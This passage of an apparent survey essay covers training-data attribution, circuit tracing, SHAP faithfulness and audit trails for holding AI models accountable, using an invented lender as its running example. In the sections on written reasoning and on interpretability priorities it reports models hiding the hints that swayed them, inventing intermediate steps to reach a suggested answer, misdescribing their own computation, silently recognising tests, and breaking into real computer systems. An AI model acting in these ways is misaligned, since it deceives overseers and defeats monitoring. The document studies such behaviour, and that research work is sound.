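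Text matching takes much less computation than gradient methods. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for long word-for-word matches between an answer and the public training data of the institute's OLMo models. These matches don't show that a document influenced the answer. The model may have learned a phrase from hundreds of other documents, and a document that shaped the answer may share no phrase with it. OLMoTrace is still useful for checking whether a model has copied something. Keyword search has the same limitation. Its standard version, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. Researchers use BM25 as a baseline, and gradient methods often fail to beat it.

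### Removing a property and looking for it

Until recently, studies of influence functions on language-model pretraining mostly assumed that the high-scoring examples were relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with controlled retraining. They picked a property, such as a grammatical pattern, then trained one model on the full data and another on the data without the sentences containing that property. If only the first model learned the property, the removed sentences had presumably taught it, and a good attribution method should rank them near the top.

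The researchers trained models with the GPT-2 design on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For facts, they also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They scored samples of about five million sentences with gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, and counted how many of each query's top ten sentences had the property. The table gives the best results for the models trained on the most data.

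| Property | Example | Share of the top ten with the property | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are" with a quantity word | "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% | worse |
| Word order in questions | "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | up to 51% | about equal |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | up to 51% | worse |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | up to 30% | 100% |
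| Facts, openly licensed text | Paris is the capital of France | up to 35% | worse |
| Facts, Wikipedia | the same | up to 26% | worse |

Keyword search probably did well on reflexives because the correct and incorrect sentences differ in a single word, such as "himself", and searching for that word finds relevant sentences. Of the three influence methods, K-FAC was the best on grammar and TrackStar was the best on facts, with K-FAC close behind. Gradient similarity was the weakest throughout.

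These results are far better than chance, since few of the five million sentences have any given property. Many of the misses were also related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn that "boy" goes with "his" and "himself". If so, a high score for that sentence is correct and the researchers' definition of a hit is too narrow.

The results for facts are the hardest to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both. In another count, 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short sentence extra weight. But they counted a sentence as a hit only if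 it named both things. For less common names, the data whose removal had erased the fact also included sentences that named just one, so some of the "misses" came from that data.

Removing the sentences also erased surprisingly few facts. Of 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia, the full model knew 20.5% and the filtered model 17.3%. The full model knew 261 facts that the filtered one did not, but the percentages imply that the filtered model also knew about 160 that the full one missed. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that filtering removed wrong answers that competed with the right ones. Without "Warsaw", for example, the model might more easily choose "Prague" as the Czech capital. They trained only once per setting, so chance may also have contributed.

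To get the figures in the table, the researchers took each training sentence's influence on the right answer and subtracted its influence on a wrong one. Someone tracing a chatbot's answer usually has no such pair and may not know whether the answer is right. Without the subtraction, the rankings stayed fairly similar for "there are", questions and facts, but the right sentence alone was not enough for reflexives and words that need a negative.

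### Invented facts and diluted evidence

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters, training it further on a small dataset of documents about made-up functions and rules. Because the facts were invented, no other text could have taught them to the model, so it was clearer which documents were responsible for its output.

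When each made-up function had one document, EK-FAC ranked the right document first about 70% of the time. When each had 50 documents, only 45% of EK-FAC's top 50 were correct. TRAK, another gradient method, dropped from about 90% to below 10%. This suggests that both methods may have trouble tracing real facts, which many documents repeat. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented names made the right documents easy to find.

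Yu and colleagues then found part of the reason. The usual loss for a token that the model predicts with probability p is −log p, and its gradient contains the factor 1 − p. When the model gives a token a probability of 99%, this factor shrinks the token's gradient to a hundredth of its size. The words that state a fact can therefore contribute almost nothing to the scores because the model has learned them so well, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further.

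Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using −log[p/(1 − p)] as the loss, and counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, this raised the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient method from 1% to 100%. The corrections also helped on an existing dataset of real facts. Retraining without EK-FAC's top documents reduced accuracy by 30% before the corrections and by 46% with both. Sindlinger and colleagues used the standard formula, so their figures may understate what gradient methods can do. But Yu and colleagues traced only single-token answers, and they urge caution about using attribution for copyright or credit.

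Berdoz and colleagues briefly train one copy of the finished model to make the generated text more likely and another to make it less likely, then rank the training passages by how much the two copies differ on them. Removing the top passages and retraining lowered the probability of the generated text more than removing passages chosen by keyword search or TrackStar. This test covered four generated sentences and a corpus of only two million tokens. The method also ignores the direction of the effect, so a highly ranked passage may have made the output less likely, and a high rank alone is not a good reason to pay the passage's author.

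### Following one training run

Someone who complains about a model is complaining about one particular model, not the average of all the models its developer might have trained. Trajectory-based methods suit this situation, because they estimate what would have happened in the same run if one example had been missing from one step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the usual estimate as

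η × ∇L(query, final weights)ᵀ × Π(I − ηₜHₜ) × ∇L(example, weights at its step)

Here η is the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The product Π has one factor for each later step and carries the disturbance to the end of training.

Deng and colleagues found that existing methods mistakenly use a formula for plain gradient descent, while most engineers train with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight according to its past gradients. They derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions with real reruns, using a rank correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

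| Model | Learning rate | Usual formula | AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | lowest | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 | highest | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2, one billion parameters | lowest | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2, one billion parameters | highest | 0.16 | 0.28 |

The correction helped in every case, but a correlation of 0.28 is far too weak a basis for deciding who gets paid. The remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps after the example, which makes long training runs especially difficult. The developer also needs records of the order of the training data.

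### Different methods blame different documents

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven language models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, while others compared the model's internal states, measured similarity of meaning with a separate model, or counted shared words. Methods of the same type often agreed on which of two documents mattered more, but agreement between types was low. The full document rankings from gradients and from similarity of meaning were almost unrelated.

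Low agreement doesn't prove that every method is wrong, since they may measure different things. But in a dispute, a publisher could choose the method that gave its articles the most credit, and an AI company could choose the one that gave them the least. Schoenegger and Roth warn about this kind of selection. A lender can likewise choose a convenient baseline or counterfactual, but the methods here disagree far more, and nobody can easily check which is right.

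### Deleting examples and rewriting them

If a few examples are responsible for a behaviour, removing them should weaken it. Rosser and Lee (2026), in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tested this on a model fine-tuned with about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours, including presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods ranked highest for it, then retrained the model. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random.

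Rosser and Lee also found that training on coding problems alone brought out all of the behaviours except refusal, though some more weakly. Their best guess is that the model had already picked up most of these habits in earlier training, and that fine-tuning only elicited them. If so, the model's habit of presenting both sides can't usefully be traced to particular fine-tuning examples, because almost any set of examples would have elicited it. They think fine-tuning did teach the model to refuse requests and to validate feelings, but of these two behaviours, filtering removed only refusal.

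The methods worked better when the researchers deliberately put the cause in the training data. A model trained on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations gave harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 random examples reduced this to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced it to 12.2%. Another language model, used to assess the text of each example, identified nearly all the bad advice, and removing the examples it identified reduced the rate to zero. This assessment did not involve examining the trained model, so it identified bad examples without measuring their influence.

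Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Concept Influence* by changing the query. A standard influence function explains one particular piece of text, so it tends to find training examples with similar wording. Concept influence instead measures each example's effect on a direction in the network's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil". On four datasets in which half the examples were deliberately bad, removing the examples it ranked highest reduced the trait more than removing those chosen by standard influence functions. A shortcut that only compares the network's activity on each example with the trait direction took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. The shortcut does not estimate what would happen without the example, so it is useful for screening data but is poor evidence of cause.

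In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how fine-tuning examples influence a model's habit of declining to answer unanswerable questions. For each of four models, they used EK-FAC to select an influential 2.5% of the examples. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But keeping the questions and rewriting the answers had strong effects in both directions, generally larger than those of rewriting randomly chosen examples.

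The same pattern appeared in a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The original model scored 0.841 on one benchmark. Deleting the examples that influence scores ranked as most helpful lowered the score only to 0.825, while rewriting their answers to comply with harmful requests lowered it to 0.416. Rewriting random examples in the same way lowered it to 0.631. Influence scores can therefore help an engineer find good places to intervene. But they are weak evidence that the original examples caused the behaviour, because the model learns something from a rewritten example that it did not learn from the original.

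### What credit or blame would require

An author who wants payment needs evidence of how their whole body of work affected the kind of output in dispute. The linear datamodeling score, a common test of attribution methods, comes fairly close to testing whether a method can provide that evidence.

 

*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes the procedure for GPT-2. The procedure takes 100 models, each retrained on a random half of the data, adds up the influence scores of the examples in each half, and checks whether the totals rank the models correctly on a query. A method that does well on random halves could still be wrong about one author's influence.

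A more direct test would remove everything that one author or dataset supplied, retrain several times with different random seeds, and compare the disputed outputs with those of models retrained without an equally large random set of data. The parties would have to choose the attribution method beforehand. If its scores predicted the results for many authors better than keyword search did, they would deserve some weight in a dispute. Retraining a large model for every complaint would be too expensive, so the tests would have to use smaller models trained on similar data, and someone would have to show that the results carry over to the large model.

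*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) proposes judging attribution instead by whether it helps developers make better decisions about pretraining. That is a sensible test for an engineering tool, but a ranking could help a developer choose data even if it divided credit incorrectly among the people who wrote it.

Even perfect predictions would not settle how to share the credit. Suppose 20 newspapers report the same fact and any one report is enough to teach it to a model. Deleting one report changes nothing, so the leave-one-out measure gives each newspaper no credit. Data Shapley, which applies the Shapley value to training examples, would give each a twentieth. Both calculations are correct, and retraining the model could not show which is fairer. Wührl and colleagues propose that creators, users and companies negotiate such questions case by case. They note that a blanket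 licence could pay people without detailed tracing, but a writer who wants to build a reputation needs the model to credit the particular work.

Blame requires more than a causal link, because a document can affect an output without its author having done anything wrong. For example, a novelist who described a poisoning accurately did not choose to include the novel in a medical chatbot's training data.

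## The view that the network's internal computation must be traced

Training-data attribution may suggest where a network learned something, and feature attribution shows which parts of an input mattered, but neither describes the steps between the input and the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think those steps are a deep network's real reasons. Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". High attribution scores for "capital" and "Dallas" would fit the model having worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, but they would also fit it having memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

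The difference could matter a great deal to a lender that scored free-text applications. If an applicant wrote about going back to work after having a baby, a deep network might lower the score because it had learned to detect gaps in earnings, or because it had learned to detect mothers. The words could get the same attribution scores in both cases, so someone would have to look at the network's internal features to tell which it was.

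### Finding the internal features

Tracing a network's computation through its individual units, or neurons, is difficult because many of them seem to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

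A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It takes the list of numbers x that describes the first network's activity at some point, and rebuilds it by adding up patterns from a large dictionary. Each pattern is a candidate internal feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (a penalty that grows with the features' activity)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term rewards accuracy. The second pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and features that are active only rarely often turn out to have one recognisable meaning. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it most.

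A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one point but not how the network got from one state to the next. A transcoder captures that change by taking the input to one of the network's processing steps and predicting the output, using few features. An analyst can then replace the step with the transcoder and follow the calculation through its features. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained both kinds of model on an image generator, and the transcoders balanced accuracy and sparsity as well as the autoencoders or slightly better.

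### From the prompt to the output

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) sets out the method that most later work follows. In the language models studied, attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process the information at each position. The researchers replaced the MLP layers with transcoder features, each of which reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. They kept the attention layers and, for each prompt, held the pattern of attention between positions fixed.

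With those patterns fixed, the effect of one feature on the next is a simple product:

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

If a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of weight 1.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 3 to that feature's input. A feature's total input is the sum of all such contributions, as in the invented lender's formula. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with the prompt at one end, the output word at the other and weighted arrows through the features in between. The graph also has error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and can't be interpreted. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software keeps only the most influential parts. The default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about 20%.

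Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, using 30 million features. For the Dallas prompt, they grouped related features by hand and found one path from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another from "capital" to "say a capital". The two paths met at "say Austin", which raised the probability of the word "Austin". The graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". The model therefore seems to have both reasoned in two steps and used a memorised shortcut, which scores on the input words could not have shown.

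A graph describes the replacement model, but the original model might work differently, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the original. They suppressed a group of features by setting its activity to a negative multiple of its normal value, then ran the rest of the model's computation from there. They amplified a group by raising its activity.

| Change inside the model | Result |
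|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives an answer that isn't a capital |
| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The researchers found the "California" features by tracing the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because it should not have made the model answer "Sacramento" if the model relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. The suppression tests are a little less convincing. Multiplying a feature by a negative number is a stronger intervention than removing it, and may put the model into a state that it never reaches by itself.

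### How much of a model this explains, and at what cost

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the closest available estimate of how much of a large model's behaviour researchers can trace, but it is generous because the team picked the prompts and judged its own success. Even in the successful cases, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

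Tests of the method as a whole gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ran the full replacement for a small 18-layer model without correcting its errors. It predicted the same next word as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that excluded words the original predicted easily. They also removed features from the original model and compared the effects on other features with the strength of the links in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good support for single links. But when they disturbed the original and the replacement in the same way, the differences between them grew with every layer, so a long chain of links deserves less trust than a short one.

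Holding attention fixed leaves another gap. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a graph shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. If a lender's network refused an application because it attended to one sentence and ignored another, the graph would not show why the network attended to that sentence and not the other.

Computing a graph takes much less time than reading it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that, once the transcoders are trained, computing a graph takes seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion. According to Lindsey and colleagues, an experienced person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, and the intervention tests can take more time. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to a model that also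 takes images, still relies on human experts to work out the final circuit.

Each graph explains the choice of one word or word fragment. A lender that refused 10,000 people a year and traced one output for each would need 10,000 to 20,000 hours of expert time, or about six to twelve full-time analysts. At the success rate above, about 7,500 of those people would get no satisfying explanation.

### Scoring internal features with SHAP

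Scoring the internal features directly, as SHAP does for inputs, would take less computation than building the graph. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether such scores match what the features do. They used GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at one of its layers. They trained two simple classifiers to tell from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifiers' outputs. Then they raised each of 116 features in the language model and measured how much the model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

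They compared the scores with these effects using two rank correlations, each of which is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Importance faithfulness ignores signs and measures whether the features with the largest scores also have the largest effects. Directional faithfulness keeps the signs, so it also measures whether features with positive scores push the model towards "wonderful". A method can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, if three features have scores of 3, −2 and 1 and effects of −6, 4 and −2, importance faithfulness is 1 and directional faithfulness is −1.

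| Classifier that SHAP explained | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Small neural network | 0.279 | −0.157 |

The importance correlations are real but weak. Neither direction result differs reliably from zero, so the sign of a score was no use for predicting which way a feature would shift the model's output.

The direction result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because the researchers averaged each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences. For a logistic regression, that average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean in those sentences and in the baseline sentences. Both sets were random samples of the same reviews, so the difference, and therefore the sign of the average, is mostly due to chance. The regression's plain weights, which avoid this problem, had a directional correlation of 0.41. When Xie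 and Al-Moubayed scored sentences one at a time and counted only active features, SHAP's directional correlation was positive but still low, at 0.14 for the regression and 0.09 for the network. The SHAP scores also described the classifiers, while the interventions acted on the language model, which may use the features differently.

In another test, they added a short emotional phrase to neutral sentences, and SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above one that hadn't 79% of the time. When they instead deleted the only emotional word from a sentence, SHAP did so only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing. If that holds for larger models, such scores would be a poor way to explain a refusal that depended on something the applicant *didn't* write.

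### Asking the model

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it takes little effort. If it were faithful to the model's internal computation, few people would use attribution graphs.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what changed its answer by adding a hint to the question. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average across several types of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

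A planted cue reveals an omission but not what the model did instead, which internal tracing can help show. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which a prompt included a suggested answer to a maths problem. The model worked backwards from the suggestion and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. For example, if the last step were to multiply by 5 and the suggested answer were 4, a model could write that the previous step came to 0.8, and the working would look sound.

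Written reasons can also be wrong without any cue. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path in the graph computes the last digit, 5, while another estimates the size of the sum, and the two combine to give 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 made the model answer 98, with the tens digit unchanged. But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

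As models improve, there is less reason to expect written reasoning to be more reliable on hard problems. That expectation is reasonable when a model can't solve the problem without writing out the steps. Jack Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

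Some newer methods try to combine the two sources. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces circuits for selected words in the written reasoning to find places where the text and the computation disagree. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to rebuild the activity from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognised that it was being tested without writing so. The descriptions are far quicker to read than a graph, but training rewards them for enabling accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked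 their findings with other methods.

### Where researchers think this stands

The two best-known teams in the field have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress on practical tasks. A year later, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team had aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. That work includes watching for misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text and finding the causes of incidents such as Claude models breaking into real computer systems.

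Both teams still try to look inside models, but they have changed how complete an account they expect to get. Lindsey argues that the need to look inside has become more urgent, since outside methods may catch less as models write down less of their reasoning.

Nick Cammarata is more hopeful in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the early evidence for superposition, which he now thinks he misread. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. If he is right, researchers could study the network itself instead of a replacement that matches it only part of the time. He admits that the percentage depends on what counts as one job. Even if researchers knew what most neurons respond to, they would still have to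 trace how thousands of them combined to produce one output.

A traced path that survives an intervention, like the one through Texas, is good evidence that the model used that step, but failing to find a path is much weaker evidence that it did not. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their methods would very likely miss important computation, so finding no problem should only slightly reduce the suspicion that a model is dangerous. Similarly, a lender that has to answer for its model could not show that the network had ignored an applicant's sex just because its analysts found no "mother" feature behind a refusal.

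## The view that records and tests matter more than explanations

Kroll and others think that people can hold an organisation accountable for its deep networks without tracing the networks' internal computation. A lender should have to show who built its model, from which data, for what purpose and with what results. A forum can judge all of this without knowing why the network gave one applicant a low score. If accountability did depend on tracing the computation, nobody could hold an organisation responsible for most of what its deep networks do.

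### Judging the people who chose the model

Kroll argues from traceability that people must answer for a model, because it can't justify itself to a court or pay a fine. A court or other forum therefore judges the people who picked the data, set the cut-off and approved the release. If the organisation keeps records, they provide evidence of those choices. A lender that can't say why it thought its model was fit for lending has failed to account for its conduct, whether or not anyone understands the network.

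Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019), in *Decision Provenance*, reach a similar view from a legal perspective. For them, accountability means working out who is responsible for an event and who owes whom an explanation, which may or may not involve examining the model's internals. They propose that organisations record decision provenance, the chain of inputs that led to a decision and its effects. Suppose a bank reports a missed payment by mistake, a credit bureau passes on a count of two missed payments, and the invented lender refuses the loan. A feature attribution would show that missed payments lowered the score by 0.9. Decision provenance would show where the mistake entered and which other lenders had received the wrong count.

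In *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez treat interpretable models as only one of several routes to accountability. Others include openness about data and process, inspection of outputs, performance tests before and after release, and properties that designers guarantee in advance.

### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London thinks careful testing deserves more trust than a plausible explanation when people understand causes poorly. He compares opaque models with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. London also points out that doctors have harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less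 likely to return, until clinical trials showed otherwise.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) build on London's work. They argue that people trust paracetamol, for example, because of the trials, regulators and doctors behind it. They also argue that understanding is not enough for trust. For example, a formula for allocating donor organs might be simple, fully public, and fair except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. Anyone who read the formula would trust it less.

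London's argument supports using a model only for the task on which it has been tested. He applies this to the pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a low risk of death. The prediction was correct for patients who got the usual aggressive care, but using it to decide who needed that care would have been a mistake. He would limit each model to its validated uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That is a good rule, but in this case the researchers spotted the danger by inspecting the model. A trial that sent home the patients the model rated low-risk might also have revealed it, but only after some of them had died.

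The comparison with medicine is also weaker for lending, because a lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could approve a small random share of applicants below the cut-off and see whether they repay. This would cost money but be much closer to a drug trial.

The argument is contested even within medicine. Thomas Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, worries that opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings and that clinicians use it well. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. The invented lender's score decides cases by itself, so a black box in its place would be the more worrying kind.

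### Justifying a decision instead of explaining it

In *Against Interpretability*, Maya Krishnan (2020) objects to interpretability as a goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. A lender could check for discrimination by comparing how its model treats men and women with similar finances, without interpreting the network.

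Krishnan also separates the cause of an output from its justification. In a passage quoted in Andrea Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, Krishnan compares describing a network's causal path to a person explaining an answer with "an account of how their neurons are firing". She does not claim to have made a decisive case for dropping the concept of interpretability.

Łukasz Górski's *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) makes a related argument about credit scoring. Górski uses a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and what reasons support it. A judge's mood may affect a ruling, but the losing side expects to receive facts, law and argument, not an account of that mood. A judge who relied on an expert witness can't just write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank relying on a credit score should meet the same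 standard. He regards weights and attribution scores as tools for developers, and says giving them to applicants satisfies transparency rules only formally.

According to Górski, a justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual rules, with an argument that connects them to the decision. The invented lender might write that the applicant earns €3,000 a month, has a debt ratio of 0.5 and has missed two payments. It might add that it lends only when it estimates at least a 50% chance of repayment, that past borrowers in similar circumstances repaid about a third of the time, and that the applicant can dispute any of these facts. The applicant could understand and challenge every part of this letter. The lender would need outcome records to support the claim about past borrowers.

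Babic and colleagues similarly distinguish the reasons that moved someone to act from the reasons that make the act right. They note that an American appeals court reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and doesn't ask what really drove the judge. They think people subject to automated decisions have a right to a justification, meaning an acceptable ethical case for how the system distributes benefits and harms.

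Robbins objects in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* that people who already had a list of acceptable considerations for a decision would have no use for machine learning. Babic and colleagues answer that a law school might decide to consider only college grades and an admissions test, and still need a model to find the best way to combine them. The invented lender likewise used its past loans to weight its three features.

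The comparison with an appeals court fails when the hidden reason for a decision is what makes it wrong. If a network marked an applicant down for being a mother, a letter about her debts could give respectable grounds for refusal and hide the discrimination. Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would matter to an appeals court, and discrimination seems similar. Defenders of records and tests can reply that an investigator could remove the references to motherhood from the application and run the model again, or check whether the lender approved other people with the same income, debts and missed payments. Both tests depend on good records, but neither requires an account of the network's inner workings.

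### What an organisation should keep

The most basic record is a stored copy of every version of the model and its training data. A label such as "credit model 3" isn't enough, because someone can change the file without changing the label. *From Traceability to Justifiability* cites a study of the largest public model registry in which about 41% of changes to models' weights appeared in neither the name nor the documentation. A hash is safer. It is a short code computed from a file's contents, and in practice it changes if anyone alters even one character.

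Model cards are short documents that describe what a model can do, how its developers evaluated it and where it falls short. Datasheets do the same for datasets. Ojewale and colleagues call such documents snapshots because they describe a model at its release but not what happened to it later. Decision logs fill part of this gap with an entry for each case. In an internal audit, employees check the documents, logs and tests, ideally throughout development. Ojewale and colleagues cite a proposal to audit language models at three levels: the organisation's governance, the model itself and the application built on it.

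Outcome tests compare results across groups. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White patients. The rule may still be sound if the White patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measure misses illness in Black patients. The test shows that the disparity needs investigating, but somebody still has to find out which explanation is true.

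An audit trail puts these records in chronological order. Ojewale and colleagues designed one for language models that combines technical events, such as a training run or a changed prompt, with human decisions. For example, if a manager approved a release or waived a safety check, the trail would record the manager's name, the reason and any conditions. An organisation could also require an approval in the trail before any high-risk system goes live.

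Each entry includes a hash computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash, which makes tampering visible. If someone changes the date of an approval in entry 40, the entry no longer matches its hash, and replacing that hash breaks the link to entry 41. An auditor can detect either mismatch by recomputing the hashes. Someone who controlled the whole file could also recompute every later hash, so a stronger system adds digital signatures or stores hashes with an outside service. Ojewale and colleagues built a small working version that needs few changes to existing code. They leave it to future research to determine whether such trails change how organisations behave.

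### Replaying one refusal

Suppose the applicant complains a year after the refusal. To reproduce the decision exactly, the lender needs all of the following.

| What the log must hold | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The inputs as the model received them, with sources and dates | The credit bureau may have updated its file since |
| The code that prepared the inputs | Counting missed payments over three years instead of five might give 1 instead of 2, and a score of −0.1 instead of −0.7 |
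| The exact model, identified by its hash | Retraining may have changed the weights |
| The cut-off and any other rules in force | With a cut-off of −1 instead of 0, the same score would mean approval |
| Software versions and any random seed | A network might round numbers or make random choices differently |
| The original score and decision, and any change an employee made | The lender would have nothing to compare the replay with |

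A lender using TabPFN would also have to keep the whole table of past loans that it supplied with the application. Once the lender can replay the decision, it can correct an input to see whether the result changes, or compute attributions that it didn't compute at the time. Good records therefore make many other kinds of explanation possible later.

Replay is harder with a hosted language model, which runs on a vendor's computers. The lender can't store a copy of the model, and the vendor may update or withdraw it. Even the same model may answer differently on a second run. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot (2026) report that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, the retrieved documents, the settings or the later processing. To protect privacy, the trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose can store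 hashes of requests and answers instead of the text. A hash can confirm that a disputed text is the original, but the lender can't replay a request from its hash, so it must also keep the text somewhere secure.

An agent that uses tools might look up a credit file, search for the applicant's employer and then decide what to check next. By the time of the complaint, a web page it read may have changed, and rerunning the agent might send a second email. An investigator can avoid both problems by giving the agent stored copies of the tools' original replies. But if the model words one step differently, it may make a request that has no stored reply. The lender may then have to rely on a complete record of what the agent did, which could show that it misread a bank statement but not whether it would have treated a man differently.

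Standard software doesn't yet help much. *From Traceability to Justifiability* surveys the documentation of 47 platforms for releasing software, serving models or running agents. It found none that records by default a single hash covering the model version, instructions, tools, retrieval and other settings. Of the 27 platforms for models and agents, 16 keep numbered versions by default, but these may not capture everything. On Vercel, for instance, a team can change which model answers requests without changing the recorded deployment. The survey covers the release of whole systems rather than decisions about individuals, but a lender must be able to identify the system it released in order to replay that system's decisions.

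### What records and tests miss

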